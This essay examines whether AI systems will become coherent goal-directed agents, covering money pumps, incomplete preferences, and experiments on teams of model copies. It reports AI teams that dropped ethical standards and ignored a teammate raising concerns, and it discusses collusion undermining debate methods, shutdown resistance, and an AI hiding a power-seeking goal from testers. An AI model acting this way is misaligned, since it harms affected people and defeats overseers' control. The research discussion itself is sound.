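Money-pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they rest on assumptions that could be false. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and the other conditions assume completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options. Thornley doubts that a capable agent must have complete preferences.

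Suppose Nadia can't decide between a job as a violinist at $50,000 and a job as a nurse at $60,000. If she found them equally good, an extra dollar for the violinist would make her choose that job. But even an extra $1,000 wouldn't, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She might give up the violinist's job for the nurse's, and later give up nursing for a violinist's job at $49,000, losing $1,000 a year for nothing.

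However, her preferences don't force her to make either swap. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the violin at $50,000, she refuses it at $49,000 and stays a nurse. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the last offer to nursing. The academic with three contracts can't use this rule so easily, because refusing the final swap would mean keeping contract B, and the academic prefers A to B even after paying the fee.

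Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backward from them. Yet no utility function describes Nadia, because it would have to give nursing the same number as each violin job while giving the two violin jobs different numbers.

Some readers replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behavior to some kind of consistency, and a few of the results in the table meet that definition. This is mostly a dispute about a label, because Nadia avoids losses without a complete ranking under either definition.

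Money pumps therefore give an agent a reason to get rid of cycles in its preferences, but they don't determine how quickly it will. Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments imply some pressure on AI systems. In her later essay for AI Impacts, she adds that the pressure has finite strength, so how fast it would change a given system is an empirical question. People and firms face the same pressure, but it hasn't turned them into utility maximizers.

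### Committees with vetoes

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that a group can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. If each member of a committee has a utility function and can veto any change, the committee accepts a trade only if it makes no member worse off. No series of trades can then bring the committee back to where it started minus a fee. But it may refuse both to swap X for Y and to swap Y for X, which leaves a gap in its preferences like Nadia's. Wentworth suggested that financial markets, and perhaps human minds, work like such committees.

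He later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a committee have a reason to merge their goals. It gives the example of him and Lorell choosing a pizza together.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it.

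Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half, and then receive one of those two offers. With vetoes, they always keep what they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David, so both gain.

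The deal needs adjusting if one offer is more common. If they started with anchovy 80% of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. They can instead draw lots in advance so that David has only a 25% chance of giving up his veto. They then still have anchovy 80% of the time, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. David's average rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

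Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a committee will keep making deals until a single utility function describes it. They admit that this may fail if the members expect different offers or can't agree on how to share the gains. The members must also be able to bind themselves to their deals, which is often difficult for human groups. A coalition government, for instance, can't stop the next one from breaking its promises.

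Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that an agent can avoid such missed gains and still have gaps in its preferences. Petersen's agent looks ahead at whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another, and never switches to one it could have improved on earlier. He likens its remaining freedom to that of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule heads for the water, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it preferred water to hay.

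A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start instead of later. This seems right in the pizza example, since an agent that compared whole plans would choose the one in John and David's contract. The two views differ more when the agent meets options it had never considered. Petersen proves that in such cases some gaps in the agent's preferences can remain however many choices it faces. Thornley hopes to use gaps of this kind to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

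Even a complete merger would make choices consistent without unifying goals. John and David would act on one ranking of pizzas, but that ranking would be a compromise between two people's tastes.

### Do the causes carry over to machines?

Trends among people would be a better guide to AI if people covered a wide range of ability. AI Impacts argues that the range is wider than many people assume. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, a gap at which the weaker player would score about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between amateur play and random moves is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

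This is a good reason not to treat all people as nearly identical. But chess players differ in how much they have practiced as well as in cognitive ability, and a beginner can improve by hundreds of rating points without becoming more intelligent. The budget tests also couldn't reveal a trend far above the human range, because many people already score close to 1.

AI agents are also selected differently from firms. A firm survives as long as it earns enough, which is how an airline could keep a poor pricing program for 25 years. Developers training an AI agent on tasks can reward it after each attempt and adjust it many thousands of times. An agent that keeps undoing its own work finishes fewer tasks, so this training should improve internal coordination much faster than competition improves it in firms.

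Training has less influence on a model's goals outside the tasks it was trained on. Sohl-Dickstein points out that people use models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. In reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, there is usually no fixed objective even during training. The process often uses attempts by outdated versions of the model and involves several models that influence one another.

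Customers may not want a perfect utility maximizer either. Grace notes that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Such a robot could keep a house tidy without looking for ways to make it tidier, and nothing in its design would push it to become more coherent.

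AI systems may also be easier to inspect and alter than people. People avoid framing effects better when they see both versions of a question, but they rarely see both in everyday life. A developer can give a model both versions a thousand times, find contradictions in its answers and train the model to remove them. A model that could rewrite itself might do the same.

Fixing one contradiction doesn't always make an agent's goals more coherent, though. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace thinks such failures are probably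 rarer than real improvements, but they show that an agent can keep correcting itself without getting closer to a sensible set of goals.

### Are corporations a reassuring example?

Grace also tests the whole argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals match humanity's exactly. They can also do far more than any individual. By the argument's logic, they should gradually take control of the future. Most people instead think of them as a source of serious but manageable problems.

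Grace concludes that the argument about AI is incomplete without an explanation of how AI differs from corporations. For example, corporations may be harmless enough because the people inside can restrain them, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes several general differences between the two. Corporations are far better than individuals at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner. But a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 would have played only about as well as its best player. Corporations also think no faster than their employees, and they rarely improve how they think. For example, few have set up internal markets in which staff bet on the company's future, perhaps because the predictions would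 embarrass managers.

Yudkowsky adds that employees don't all work toward the same goals. An executive may give up company profit to avoid going to prison, and most companies would rarely act against the personal interests of everyone in them. An AI system could lack these limits. It could also think faster, improve its own workings, and run more copies of itself as it gained computing power.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* likewise calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between faster minds, better minds, and large groups of minds, and places corporations closest to the last.

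These differences supply what Grace said was missing more than they refute her. They also weaken the inference from messy firms to messy AI, because some of the reasons firms are messy, such as employees' private interests, may not apply to machines. But most of these differences are predictions about future systems. Yudkowsky expects the copies of an advanced AI to cooperate perfectly, and researchers have begun to test how well copies of current models work together.

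### Do copies of one model make a coherent team?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI models with teams of copies of the same model. The AIs acted as consultants in ten tasks and wrote software in two others. The consulting clients' requests resembled real cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One client, for example, was a bank that wanted higher profits from its loans.

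Teams of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote proposals with higher business value and lower ethical standards than the model wrote alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal rated the single model's proposals 0.72 for ethics and the teams' proposals 0.38. Transcripts suggest this happened because agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, didn't consider the ethics of the whole project, and because, when an agent raised concerns, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

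The model lacked goal stability, since it traded profit against ethics differently when it worked as a team. But these teams weren't a hot mess in the usual sense. If the agents had mainly undone each other's work, the proposals should have been worse in both respects.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

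No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14. In a similar task, agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, which was more popular.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Articles free of misinformation, team compared with single agent |
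|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other, so capability didn't predict how well a model kept its priorities when the work was divided. The earlier study, by Shen and colleagues, also had mixed results. When they replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in the sepsis and consulting tasks but remained in the news task. They also found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, one of which scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

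Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. This may overstate how much the behaviors explain, because the AI model that labeled the transcripts had access to each program's results. In the news task, the same behaviors explained much less of the difference.

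Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a shared document about it. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results. Human groups can also become more consistent by giving one person authority, but that person may have rivals who want something else. The agents were copies and had no such conflict, so they mainly needed one of them to take responsibility.

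Other research on AI teams describes similar failures. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent may put its own role above the team's task. For instance, an agent that checks answers may insist on accepting only those beyond doubt. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) argues that agents with opposed goals tend to drift into an agreement that satisfies neither goal. However, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting agents to think about what the others will do can move a group toward shared goals.

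A team can also become too unified. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a way to tell when several agents act as one agent with a goal of its own. This matters for safety methods in which AI systems argue against each other to help people find the truth, because these methods fail if the systems collude.

These experiments support part of the analogy with firms. Like the airline's departments, copies of one model can coordinate badly without having different goals. But people can change an AI team's structure with a few lines of instructions and rerun it 30 times, which an airline can't do with its departments.

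### Does an AI system have to be coherent to be dangerous?

Some critics of the hot mess theory think the danger from an AI system depends on how much influence it has over the world rather than how coherent it is. People are inconsistent and change their goals, yet they build roads and helicopters, and the survival of gorillas depends on what people decide.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues, in reply to Grace, that governments are a better guide than corporations to the risks of powerful AI because they are the most powerful human organizations. Governments have caused great disasters despite having some of the least unified goals of any organization.

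Sohl-Dickstein's own formula, in which effectiveness is capability multiplied by the fraction of it applied coherently, supports the critics. An agent with a capability of 10 and a coherence of 80% has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a coherence of 30% has an effectiveness of 30. The second agent's coherence would have to fall to 8% for the two to be equally effective.

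AI developers also select for this product, not just intelligence. Suppose a company can release the model that scores 30 or another with a capability of 60 and a coherence of 70%, which scores 42. It will probably choose the second, because it finishes more of its customers' work. So even if intelligence and coherence don't go together in nature, successful AI models could become both more intelligent and more coherent. The length of tasks that models can finish has grown rapidly, which suggests that this is happening, at least for the kind of coherence needed to finish a task.

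Coherence still affects what kind of harm is likely. To seize power in secret, an AI system would have to pursue the same goal for months, across many conversations and copies, and hide it from everyone who tested it. A system without stable goals and internal coordination could still cause a blackout, but it would have trouble carrying out such a plan.

Sohl-Dickstein adds that incoherent systems are less likely to surprise us, because their flaws will be obvious at every stage of development. This is plausible for common errors but not for rare ones. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, developers who test it 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

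The formula also treats coherence as a single number, but an agent can be much more coherent in one area than in others, as Reliant's trading desk showed. An AI system might apply 30% of its capability coherently on average but 90% when it breaks into computers, perhaps because its developers trained it heavily on programming. If its capability were 100, its effectiveness would be 30 on an average task and 90 in a cyberattack.
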